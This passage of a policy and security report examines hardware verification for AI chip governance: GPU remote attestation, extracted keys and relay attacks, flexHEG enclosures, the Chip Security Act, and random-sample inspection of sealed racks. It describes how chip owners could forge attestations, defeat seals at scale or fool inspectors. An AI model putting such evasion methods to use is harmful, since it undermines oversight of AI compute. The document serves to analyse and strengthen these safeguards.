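With random settings and the fan on, the designer must choose between a system that would erase its keys almost at once and one that would miss three needles out of four. Adjusting the surface nearly removes the effect of the fan, but the system still misses at least a fifth of the needles, mainly because of the narrow frequency band. With the full range of frequencies and no fan, it missed none.

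The surface can also make the system harder to deceive. Staat and colleagues assumed that an intruder could not predict how his needle would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues consider a stronger intruder, who has an exact copy of the computer to practise on and can interfere with the measurement. If the device keeps the surface's setting random and secret, he does not know which signal to imitate. At the frequencies that most favoured the defence, he escaped detection less than 10 percent of the time. Like Johnston's seals, this defence depends on a secret the intruder cannot recreate. The team has not yet combined it with the adjustment for the fan, which needs one carefully chosen setting instead of a random one.

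### A spinning mesh

Götte and Scheuermann propose to make a cheap, coarse mesh secure by spinning it around the protected computer, which stays still. The mesh consists of ordinary circuit boards. An intruder must either work on the mesh while it moves or slow it down, and an accelerometer on the mesh detects braking.

Staat and colleagues give the rotation speed as more than 500 revolutions per minute. At 500, a person circling with the module half a metre from its axis would experience about 140 times the force of gravity, so an intruder would need a robot. Götte and Scheuermann assume an attacker such as a secret service, which knows the complete design and may spend months on one attack. They also want a university electronics laboratory to be able to build the module from standard parts.

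The design has a weak spot at the axis, where the mesh moves slowly, so the shaft needs additional protection. The motor also uses power, and the bearings wear out. Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype to test supplying power and data to the spinning part and using an automotive accelerometer to detect braking. They concluded that such a sensor and a coarse mesh already provide useful security. But they ran the accelerometer tests without the vertical parts of the mesh, so the results are little evidence of how small an intrusion a finished module would detect.

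## What AI chips can attest without an enclosure

Some AI accelerators can already prove something about themselves to a remote inspector without a mesh or foil around them. Like Johnston's "anti-evidence" seals, they store a secret, but theirs is a permanent key that stays in the chip even if someone opens the server, works on it and closes it again.

### Keys, firmware and encrypted processing

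*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes these features in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses on each chip, keeps the matching public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key. Only the holder of the private key can produce the chip's signatures, but anyone can check them with the public key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for each chip, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a GPU it made.

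The H100 runs its built-in control software, or firmware, only if NVIDIA has signed it, so an owner can't simply install a version that misreports what the chip is doing.

The third feature is confidential computing, which leaves data unencrypted only inside a protected area. Data is routinely encrypted on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, which the machine's operator can read. On an H100 server, the customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The program sends encrypted data to the GPU, which decrypts it inside its own package. A cloud company can then run a customer's AI model without being able to read it.

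The operator has to switch this mode on. The H100 then calculates as fast as before, but encryption limits traffic between the CPU and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA advertises that its current products reach up to 98 percent of the performance they have with the mode off.

Outsiders can check only part of this, because much of the software is secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues intercepted communication between the H100 and its software to reconstruct how the chip's protection works. They had the host computer try to read about 4.2 million locations in the chip's control area. It got non-zero values from nearly 8 percent of them with confidential mode off, but from only 1,042 with it on. The researchers could not tell what these 1,042 locations were for. They also found that the host could still see some information about commands and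 their timing, although the chip encrypted most of the data.

### From challenge to signed reply

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented H100. It will not release the model's decryption key until it knows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. Remote attestation gives it a signed report. The steps below combine accounts by Nertney and by Gu and colleagues. The last column marks where the result depends on nobody having tampered with the hardware.

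| | What happens | What it assumes about the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At startup, the GPU checks the firmware's signature and computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the firmware and settings. | Nobody has altered the circuits that do the checking. |
| 2 | The GPU combines its fused secret with firmware hashes to make an attestation key, and certifies that key with its device key. | Nobody has read the secret out of the chip. |
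| 3 | The verifier sends a fresh random number. | Nothing. |
| 4 | Software on the server passes the number to the GPU. | The CPU's protection is intact, and the number goes to the GPU in that server. |
| 5 | The GPU returns a report containing the number and the hashes, signed with the attestation key. | Nobody else has the attestation key. |
| 6 | The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. | NVIDIA would know if someone had extracted a key. |
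| 7 | The verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved values. | Nothing beyond the earlier steps. |

The CPU has to pass a similar check before a separate server releases the model's decryption key, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains.

These steps are good at catching changes to software. If the operator tries to reuse Monday's satisfactory report on Tuesday, it will contain the wrong random number. If he finds a way to load different firmware, the GPU will derive a different attestation key and the hashes will not match the approved values.

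The attestation report has room for 64 measurements of components such as firmware and settings. Opening the server doesn't change the firmware's hash, so attestation can't replace a seal on the case.

### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA designed the H100 to withstand "basic" physical attacks, such as attaching a recording device to the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Nertney lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope but does not define them. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or memory. The H100 does not encrypt the memory inside the package because NVIDIA considers that memory secure against common tools.

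Gu and colleagues say such attacks are technically challenging and have a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. This should deter someone who has rented or stolen a single GPU, but it is less of a deterrent to a prover that owns thousands and can ruin some while practising.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) draws the same line between basic and sophisticated attacks for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In its guide to deploying protected cloud software on these GPUs, NVIDIA says more bluntly that confidential computing "considers most physical attacks out of scope" and that the host computers should be in physically secure data centres.

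NVIDIA is less careful in its marketing. *What Is Confidential Computing?* describes attestation as cryptographic proof that computing equipment is "genuine and unmodified". That is a fair description for firmware and settings, but it is true of the hardware only if nobody has carried out one of the attacks that NVIDIA excludes.

The advice about secure data centres makes sense for NVIDIA's usual customer, who worries about a dishonest administrator at a cloud company or an intruder on its network. Guards and locked doors keep most other people away from the machines. But they do little to reassure a verifier when the prover employs the guards, as in nuclear safeguards.

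One of NVIDIA's newer options, Confidential Bare Metal, fits this situation even less well. It lets an AI company run its models on dedicated servers that someone else owns. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the servers' owner is outside the trust boundary, while the AI company's own host software and administrators "remain trusted". This protects the AI company from the servers' owner, but those administrators are among the people a regulator has to guard against when checking the company.

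NVIDIA also excludes denial of service. An operator can always cut the power or disconnect the GPU, which leaves the verifier without a report, like a truck owner whose "all OK" code has not arrived.

### Encrypting a whole rack

Large AI models run on many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Hopper's confidential mode for eight GPUs leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, so someone who tapped the links might be able to read it. Blackwell encrypts the links among up to eight GPUs.

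NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The company describes the rack, including its internal connections, as one security domain, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts "every bus", or data link between components. A customer can therefore spread a model over far more than eight GPUs while keeping the data sent between them encrypted, so someone who taps a link inside the rack should not be able to read it.

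The encryption does not protect the chips from someone who gets inside them, because a GPU still has to decrypt data to compute with it and still needs a signing key for attestation. NVIDIA's product page for the rack mentions no new defence against physical attacks, so there is no reason to think that NVIDIA's threat model now covers sophisticated ones.

The security domain also ends at the rack. A training run on 7,200 GPUs would need 100 racks, and the traffic between them needs separate encryption. In its technical description of the platform, NVIDIA assigns this encryption to the network cards, which have their own signed firmware and attestation. A verifier that wants assurance about the whole run would have to check those cards too.

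### Extracted keys and borrowed reports

GPU attestation also relies on the CPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine on the CPU effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with "fully trusted" status, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without protection, and could present an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. Neither Intel nor AMD changed its position when the work became public in October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

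The price matters because earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, and companies relying on these processors had argued that the attacks required an expensive laboratory. Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could carry out such attacks. Two other attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had already succeeded against an older generation of Intel servers.

Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't correct the underlying weakness in current CPUs. Some users are introducing checks that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only specific processors they know are in safe places. These measures make sense if the user trusts the data centre's operator, but they don't help much if the operator is the party under suspicion.

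The team tested Intel and AMD processors, not the Vera CPUs in NVIDIA's new rack, and did not report extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The attack requires physical access to a server, which a prover has, though most criminals don't.

Still, the experiment shows two ways in which a valid signature can mislead. The Intel keys had been extracted from the processors they were supposed to identify, so the team could sign whatever it liked. It could also use a single key to forge reports for any number of machines, whereas someone who defeats seals has to defeat each one separately. The manufacturer can revoke an extracted key, but only after finding out about the extraction.

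With the GPU, nobody needed to extract anything. A real GPU signed the report, but it was in a different computer from the one doing the work. A fresh random number does not prevent this, because it shows when the GPU signed the report but not where the GPU was.

In the summary of a June 2026 talk on attesting whole racks, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list binding separate components together "to prevent relay and substitution attacks" as one of the difficulties. A relay attack passes the attestation challenge to a device elsewhere, and a substitution attack replaces one component with another. A rack can have 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and a set of switches to bind together.

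A valid signature on a fresh challenge shows that someone recently used a particular key. To conclude that the right, untampered chip used it, the verifier must also rule out that someone extracted the key or presented the chip's report as another machine's. A prover with its own data centre could attempt both, which is why governance proposals combine attestation with physical protection. An enclosure around the GPU alone would protect its key, but the prover could still present that GPU's reports as coming from another machine. To prevent this, the enclosure could also cover the CPU and its connection to the GPU, or the verifier could establish in some other way which GPU is in which server.

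## What AI compute proposals ask of tamper-evident hardware

A verifier can rely on remote attestation only if the signing key is still inside an intact chip. Proposals for governing AI through its hardware therefore add physical protection. Some could work with seals like those used in nuclear storage, while others need an enclosure that can disable a chip before an intruder reaches it.

The proposals focus on chips because training a leading AI model takes large numbers of accelerators, which come from a highly concentrated supply chain. Within one country, a regulator might get the information it needs from cloud companies. But Petrie and Aarne point out that rival states may have no intermediary they would all trust with such a detailed view of their AI programmes, and favour hardware that lets a developer prove it has kept a rule without revealing how it builds its models.

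### Where the proposals put the protection

Petrie and Aarne's own proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work complies with a rule. A secure enclosure keeps the owner from tampering with the processor or the accelerator.

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 1,000 accelerators. Before a run, the developer lists the accelerators that will exchange data. Each guarantee processor sends the list to an outside authority and gets back the public keys of the approved accelerators. It then encrypts everything its accelerator sends, so that only those accelerators can read it. If the developer connects a 1,001st accelerator, that accelerator can't decrypt anything it receives. Afterwards the guarantee processors can sign a certificate that the run stayed within the limit, without showing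 the verifier the model.

This works only if no data can bypass the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing it on the path that all data takes into and out of the accelerator, perhaps by replacing the network card. The processor could be fairly small, because rechecking the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip would need only about half a percent of the chip's computing power.

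The Oxford verification report of 2025 uses much larger enclosures, from a pod (a group of connected racks) up to a whole data centre. A low-trust design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on AI risk, combines seals with other checks, so a prover that defeats a seal still has to get past those. Embedded off-switches, also proposed in 2025, put the protection inside the chip. The designer spreads security blocks across the chip, which makes it harder to bypass the off-switch by disabling one component.

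### Three jobs for an enclosure

These designs give physical protection up to three jobs.

| Job | Example | Is a tamper-evident device enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing later that someone tampered | An inspector has to decide whether to trust a year of usage records. | Yes, if inspectors can reach the device and would notice a defeat. |
| Stopping a tampered chip from working | A state leaves a treaty and opens its racks. | No. The device has to be tamper-responsive. |
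| Protecting a secret | An intruder wants a signing key or a copy of an AI model. | Only if the secret becomes worthless once its owner knows of the theft. |

The first job is to reveal tampering with stored records, which is the kind of job seals were made for. In one version, the hardware takes snapshots of an accelerator's memory at random moments and securely stores a hash of each one. At an audit, the developer hands over full snapshots that match the hashes, with the code and data that explain how the accelerator got from one snapshot to the next. If the seals are intact, the auditor has some reason to believe that nobody interfered with the hashes. If they are broken, the records are suspect, and the auditor can investigate without any chip having to stop working.

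For the second job, the enclosure has to act on its own. It could erase firmware that the accelerator needs, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated state. The state would need to obtain the firmware only once to get all its accelerators working again, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

They therefore describe ways of destroying the chip. Capacitors could charge during normal operation and discharge into the chip when a sensor detects an intrusion. A manufacturer could add them to existing designs. Alternatively, the chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that conduct permanently after a high voltage is applied. The chip would work only if the antifuses were in the right pattern. They think this would be highly effective, but chip designers would have to build it in from the start. The most experimental option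 is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

An embedded off-switch does part of this job without an enclosure. Because it is part of the chip, nobody can add it to existing accelerators, but an attacker has to work at the scale of the chip's circuits to remove it.

The third job is harder to classify because only some stolen secrets can be revoked. If a manufacturer learns that a signing key was stolen, it can revoke the key, and the verifier loses confidence only in reports signed since the last good inspection. Frequent checks of a tamper-evident device might therefore be enough for signing keys. A copied AI model can't be revoked, so evidence of tampering comes too late for its owner, as it does for Saltzer and Schroeder's commander who hears of the stolen plan after the battle. The owner needs an enclosure that erases the keys before an intruder can reach them.

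The two secrets also have different owners. The enclosure protects the developer's model from thieves, so the developer wants it to work, but it also protects the verifier's signing key from the developer. A developer may therefore sincerely praise an enclosure's security against outsiders while standing to gain from its weakness against insiders.

Someone also has to learn that a secret has been erased, or the owner might put a compromised accelerator back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, as in Johnston and Warner's cargo monitoring, and that someone investigate when the signal doesn't arrive.

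### Heat and cables

An AI accelerator is harder to enclose than a bank's security module because the enclosure must release a lot of heat without letting a probe in. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the accelerators alone in a rack of 72 can produce 86 kilowatts. If the rack is water-cooled and the water warms by 10 °C, about two litres must flow into and out of it every second.

The boundary can run between the chip and the plate that cools it, but the protective layer then has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the boundary runs outside the plate, air or liquid has to cross it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cooling air could pass through a metallised foam that leaves no straight line of sight into the enclosure, while radio sensors check that the foam keeps its shape. Liquid might pass through a similar layer.

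A liquid-cooled enclosure could also have its own closed loop that transfers heat to an outside loop at the wall, so no coolant would cross the boundary. But the inner loop could leak or clog, which would be one more reason to open the enclosure.

The accelerator also has to encrypt any data that leaves the boundary. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring accelerators. Encrypting and authenticating all of it would take about 68 trillion operations a second, or 3 percent of the chip's computing capacity. Traffic to the wider network is at most 128 billion bytes a second, which would take 0.5 percent.

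An enclosure around a single accelerator leaves both kinds of traffic exposed and in need of encryption, whereas one around the whole group of neighbouring accelerators leaves only the second kind exposed. If the accelerator's memory were outside the enclosure, the overhead would rise to 11 percent. These figures are rough and assume that the accelerator encrypts with its general computing power, which is less efficient than using dedicated circuits. Encryption overhead is still a reason to prefer larger enclosures. Design work is another, because a box the size of a standard tray or rack needs less tailoring to a particular chip.

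### Repairs

The need for repairs favours smaller enclosures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or between eight and nine a day. Engineers can clear some interruptions by restarting the job, but to replace a part they must open an enclosure that, for security, should stay shut permanently.

Suppose that one interruption in ten (an invented share) requires opening an enclosure. A cluster like Meta's would then need about 315 openings a year, whatever the size of its enclosures, but larger enclosures would expose more GPUs each time.

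| GPUs per enclosure | Number of enclosures | Time between openings of one enclosure | GPUs exposed per opening | Exposures per year in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 51 years | 1 | 315 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 6 years | 8 | 2,520 |
| 72 | 222 | 8 to 9 months | 72 | about 22,700 |
| 16,000 | 1 | 28 hours | 16,000 | about 5 million |

If each enclosure held one GPU, most enclosures would stay closed for the chip's working life. But inspectors would have 16,000 of them to check, and each would need its own cooling solution.

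At the other extreme, a seal on a data centre that technicians enter every day provides very little assurance. The verifier would have to control who goes in and watch what they do, which is closer to guarding a building than to sealing a container. A rack is somewhere in between. A single rack is opened every eight or nine months, which is rare enough for an inspector to attend, but 222 racks would require six visits a week.

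A legitimate repair is a good opportunity to tamper. Dishonest maintenance engineers would be hard to stop, as with bank security modules, and under these proposals they would work for the prover.

The owner could avoid openings by sealing in spare GPUs and leaving broken ones in place. At the same invented rate, and if each fault disabled one GPU, a rack of 72 would lose about six in four years. The owner would need at least 8 percent more GPUs to cover these losses, plus a few in case more failed than expected. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would find an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent significant in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if they needed the hardware to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent if they had high-level backing for it. By that guess, spares on this scale would be a serious burden under ordinary regulation, though perhaps not under a treaty that governments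 badly wanted.

Spares also work better in some networks than in others. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks connect the chips through central switches, so the rest can keep working if one fails. Google arranges its accelerators in a grid, where a failed chip obstructs traffic between the others.

### What exists so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a tamper-responsive enclosure around a working AI accelerator. The closest published experiments are probably tests of radio sensing in a server and a desktop computer. An early flexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power consumption, but does so to check its workload, not to detect an intruder.

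Some of the components are mature. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Adapting their protection to accelerators would mean changing the enclosure's shape and getting far more heat through it. The companies publish little about how their enclosures work, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the design would still work after those changes.

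Timing is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all the leading accelerators. Older accelerators would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the older accelerators would stop being useful for that work between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

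The replaceable network card is attractive because hardware that owners can add to existing accelerators would be quicker to deploy. But the card is also easier to separate from the accelerator, so it depends more on the enclosure for protection. Tamper-evident protection could be ready even sooner. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and Petrie and Aarne think the seals and cameras used in nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt. Data centres typically have cameras already, although these belong to the prover.

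States would also have to agree on who builds the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think existing tamper protection may well be inadequate for high-stakes agreements, because its makers designed it for commercial customers and milder threats. A state might suspect that a rival had hidden a weakness in the design. Experts can check a processor's logic mathematically, but they have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

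Aarne and Petrie would prefer that the parties design the enclosure together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own enclosure and put one inside the other, so that an intruder would have to get through both. Or each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's accelerators, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to break into. Nested enclosures would add cost and presumably make the cooling and repair problems worse, since heat has to cross two boundaries and a technician has to open both.

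Even with a perfect enclosure, a state could cheat by interfering with the manufacture of the accelerators, or by diverting some of them to a secret data centre and tampering with them there.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have focused on diversion, specifically the smuggling of accelerators to China. Their main proposal for tracking chips, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), but it was not yet law on 9 December 2026. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

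The Act is now part of the annual defence bill. A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote on it that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress is on track to pass the controls within days. Passage is likely but not certain, because in 2025 lobbying led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

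A full version of the Act from the summer, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows what it would do, though the December bill may differ in its details. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. It may use software, firmware or hardware, or be "a physical security mechanism", and the definition includes:

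- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company that keeps continuous control of them or from another organisation that the department considers reliable
- location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that give the department significant confidence

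The amendment does not mention seals, but a sealed rack that auditors inspect seems to fit the definition. Seals could make the audits more useful, because an auditor who only counts chips can't tell whether the owner borrowed some of them for the day. If the auditor had sealed the racks and recorded the seal numbers at the previous audit, the owner would have to defeat the seals as well as borrow the chips.

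The location checks need physical protection too. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a device that answers the server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But if someone has extracted the chip's key, a computer at the approved site could answer while the chip is on another continent.

The Act falls short of flexHEG because it concerns where a chip is and who has it, and someone can still use a chip in the right building to break a rule on training. The U.S. House of Representatives text states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It also does not direct the department to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States. Of the three jobs, the Act covers providing evidence of what has happened but not disabling chips.

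The final rule may require companies to report evidence that someone has tampered with a chip or tried to. Within two years, the department would also have to assess possible improvements, including how susceptible each method is to tampering and an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the methods "at-scale". Estimating that cost is more useful than asking whether anyone can defeat them at all. However, the text does not require anyone to attempt the attacks, and the Los Alamos team's experience suggests that most of the information comes from attempting them.

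If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026 and the summer deadlines still applied, the department would have until late July 2027 to recommend mechanisms and until the end of 2027 to require them. Improved mechanisms from the first assessment could arrive as late as the end of 2030.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, considers these periods far too long. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The criticism is fair, although the wording doesn't prevent the department from making surprise visits. The wording has also become looser since the March version that Rehman quotes, which called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The summer version calls for it only to the extent that the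 department itself recommends.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said in an interview in MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could of course do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

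Lawmakers have made some concessions to the industry. The summer text lets the department waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they would unduly burden US competitiveness.

The association is right that nobody has tried such tracking across a whole export market. But audits and inventories are not new, and the definition allows them as an alternative to location signals. Foster's account, if accurate, makes the signals look feasible too. It is not evidence that Nvidia could stop a chip's owner from tampering with them, which is a different engineering problem that the Act mostly leaves for later.

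## Whether defeatable seals can still protect a large fleet of chips

Some researchers think that seals could protect a large fleet of chips even if an intruder can defeat any single one. Unlike a thief robbing a truck, who has to defeat only one seal, a developer that wants to secretly break a limit on AI training may have to tamper with thousands of accelerators and hide the signs on all of them.

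Petrie and Aarne, in a brief argument citing the Los Alamos study of 2002, accept that intruders can apparently break some Cold War seals, but think it would probably be difficult to do so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that physical attacks by states "do not scale", because a state with a semiconductor laboratory can alter or probe individual chips, but doing this to thousands is economically implausible. Ansari thinks the right standard is the kind of assurance the IAEA seeks, where a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence that inspectors can later find.

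Both versions assume that mass tampering takes a lot of work and gives inspectors many chances to notice it. The evidence on seals casts doubt on both assumptions, though neither is entirely wrong.

### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because if a forbidden training run used many chips, they need to catch only one of them. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that inspectors choose chips at random and check each one's serial number, its stored records of past work, and the mechanism that makes those records. An owner that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

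A simplified version of Shavit's calculation shows how the odds build up. Suppose a fleet has N chips and the owner has tampered with m of them. An inspector who picks a chip at random has a chance of m/N of picking a tampered one. Let p be the chance that inspecting a tampered chip reveals the tampering. A single inspection then exposes the owner with probability p·m/N, and n inspections expose it with a probability of about

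1 − (1 − p·m/N)^n

The table applies this to a fleet of 100,000 chips, of which inspectors check 500.

| Tampered chips (m) | Chance that inspecting one reveals it (p) | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | above 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 20% |

The second row best supports the scale argument. Inspectors who check only one chip in 200, and miss nine in ten of the tampered chips they check, would still very probably catch the owner.

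That result depends on inspectors being able to trust that a flagged chip has been tampered with. Suppose they also flag 1 percent of untouched chips by mistake. In a sample of 500 from an honest fleet, they would flag about 5. In the fleet with 5,000 tampered chips and p = 0.1, they would flag about 7, of which two or three would have been tampered with. Inspectors could not distinguish the two fleets by those totals, so they would need a more reliable test for the flagged chips.

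Shavit estimated the staff needed to monitor 10 million chips worldwide. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A run a hundred times larger would need about a hundredth as many checks, because it would involve more chips.

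In this estimate, a chip that has taken part in the run for a month has a 95 percent chance of holding an incriminating record, and inspectors always find the record or notice tampering. Shavit justifies the assumption about inspectors by arguing that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. If the owner had tampered with every chip in the run, the verifier would need about 2,200 inspectors if they noticed the tampering on only one chip in ten, and no number would be enough if they never noticed it.

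### When every inspection misses the same thing

The formula treats inspections as independent. This is reasonable for the choice of chips, but much less so for the chance that inspectors notice tampering. An owner that tampers with 5,000 chips will probably use the same method on all of them, and the inspectors will probably follow the same procedure each time. If they miss the tampering in one inspection, they are therefore likely to miss it in the others.

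Suppose the verifier doesn't know whether the owner has such a method, and thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0. The chance of detection is then about 50 percent, because detection is almost certain if p is 0.9 and impossible if p is 0. Putting the average p of 0.45 into the formula would wrongly give 99.999 percent. If the inspectors checked all 100,000 chips instead of 500, the chance would still be about 50 percent.

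Zero is a plausible value, since the Los Alamos team defeated every seal it studied, at least by its own judgement of what inspectors would miss. An owner could also choose its method and would prefer a type 4 defeat, the hardest kind to detect, so the average attack is a poor guide to what inspectors would face.

A recent criminal case shows how an inspection can fail for every item at once. US prosecutors have charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

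An inspector who only read the stickers would pass every one of those replicas, however many she sampled, but she would probably discover the fraud if she switched on a single server. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors both test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering.

Still, even a good method of defeating seals sometimes leaves a mark. If an owner leaves a visible mark on one seal in 100, p is 0.01 and the chance of detection is 22 percent. If it marks one in ten, the chance is 92 percent. An owner who tampers on a large scale therefore has to work very consistently to avoid detection. But the owner can check its own work before the inspectors arrive and report the damaged seals as accidents. It would have to explain about 50 seals in the first case and 500 in the second.

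### How much work mass tampering takes

At the Los Alamos average of 1.4 minutes per seal, one person could defeat 5,000 seals in about 117 hours, or three working weeks. Ten people could do it in a day and a half. If each seal closed a rack of 72 accelerators, the owner would have to defeat only 70 seals to reach 5,000 accelerators, which would take one person less than two hours.

These times leave out practice, preparation and the changes to the chips themselves. Ansari's claim is about those changes, and the work they require depends on how deep into the hardware the owner has to go. Suppose a technician needs two hours to alter the hardware around one accelerator and test the result. (This figure and the 40 hours below are invented.) Five thousand accelerators would then take 10,000 hours, or five weeks for a team of 50. If each chip instead needed 40 hours on a specialised laboratory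 instrument, 20 instruments running day and night would take more than a year, and the owner would probably ruin some of the chips.

Designers can therefore make mass tampering much more expensive by putting the monitoring circuits inside the chip instead of on a card beside it. In either case, the seal adds little to the cost of tampering. Petrie and Aarne write that the feasibility of a large attack depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification. They think states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per device, which is the figure the scale argument depends on most.

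An attacker may also be able to use what they learn from one chip against all the others. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that found a flaw in the monitoring logic could exploit it across its whole fleet. An attacker with a single stolen signing key can also forge reports for any number of machines. Such attacks take little physical work, even against a large fleet.

Repairs give the owner a legitimate reason to open equipment, but few chips need them each year. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. That is fewer than five GPUs a year, so the rate is only a rough guide. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 450 replacements a year. An owner that tampered only during these repairs would need about eleven years to tamper with 5,000 chips, but only about six weeks to tamper with 50.

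### What could make detection likelier

If the usual inspection can't detect the owner's method, a different kind of inspection would help more than a larger sample. Suppose a laboratory examines 100 randomly chosen chips along with their seals, and recognises tampering in half of the tampered chips it examines. If 5,000 of the fleet's 100,000 chips have been tampered with, the laboratory has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If the examination destroys the chips, the owner loses a tenth of a percent of its fleet. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, since an owner can practise against a published procedure. But it would have to reveal a test to prove an accusation, so it could rely on each secret test only once or twice.

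Surprise inspections also help, by giving the owner less time to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that US officials demand the return of randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, for example to a nearby embassy. This deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country. It is less useful against tampering, because two days is plenty of time to reclose a seal or move a serial number to an untouched chip. The owner has only minutes if an inspector is already in the building and goes straight to a rack of her choice.

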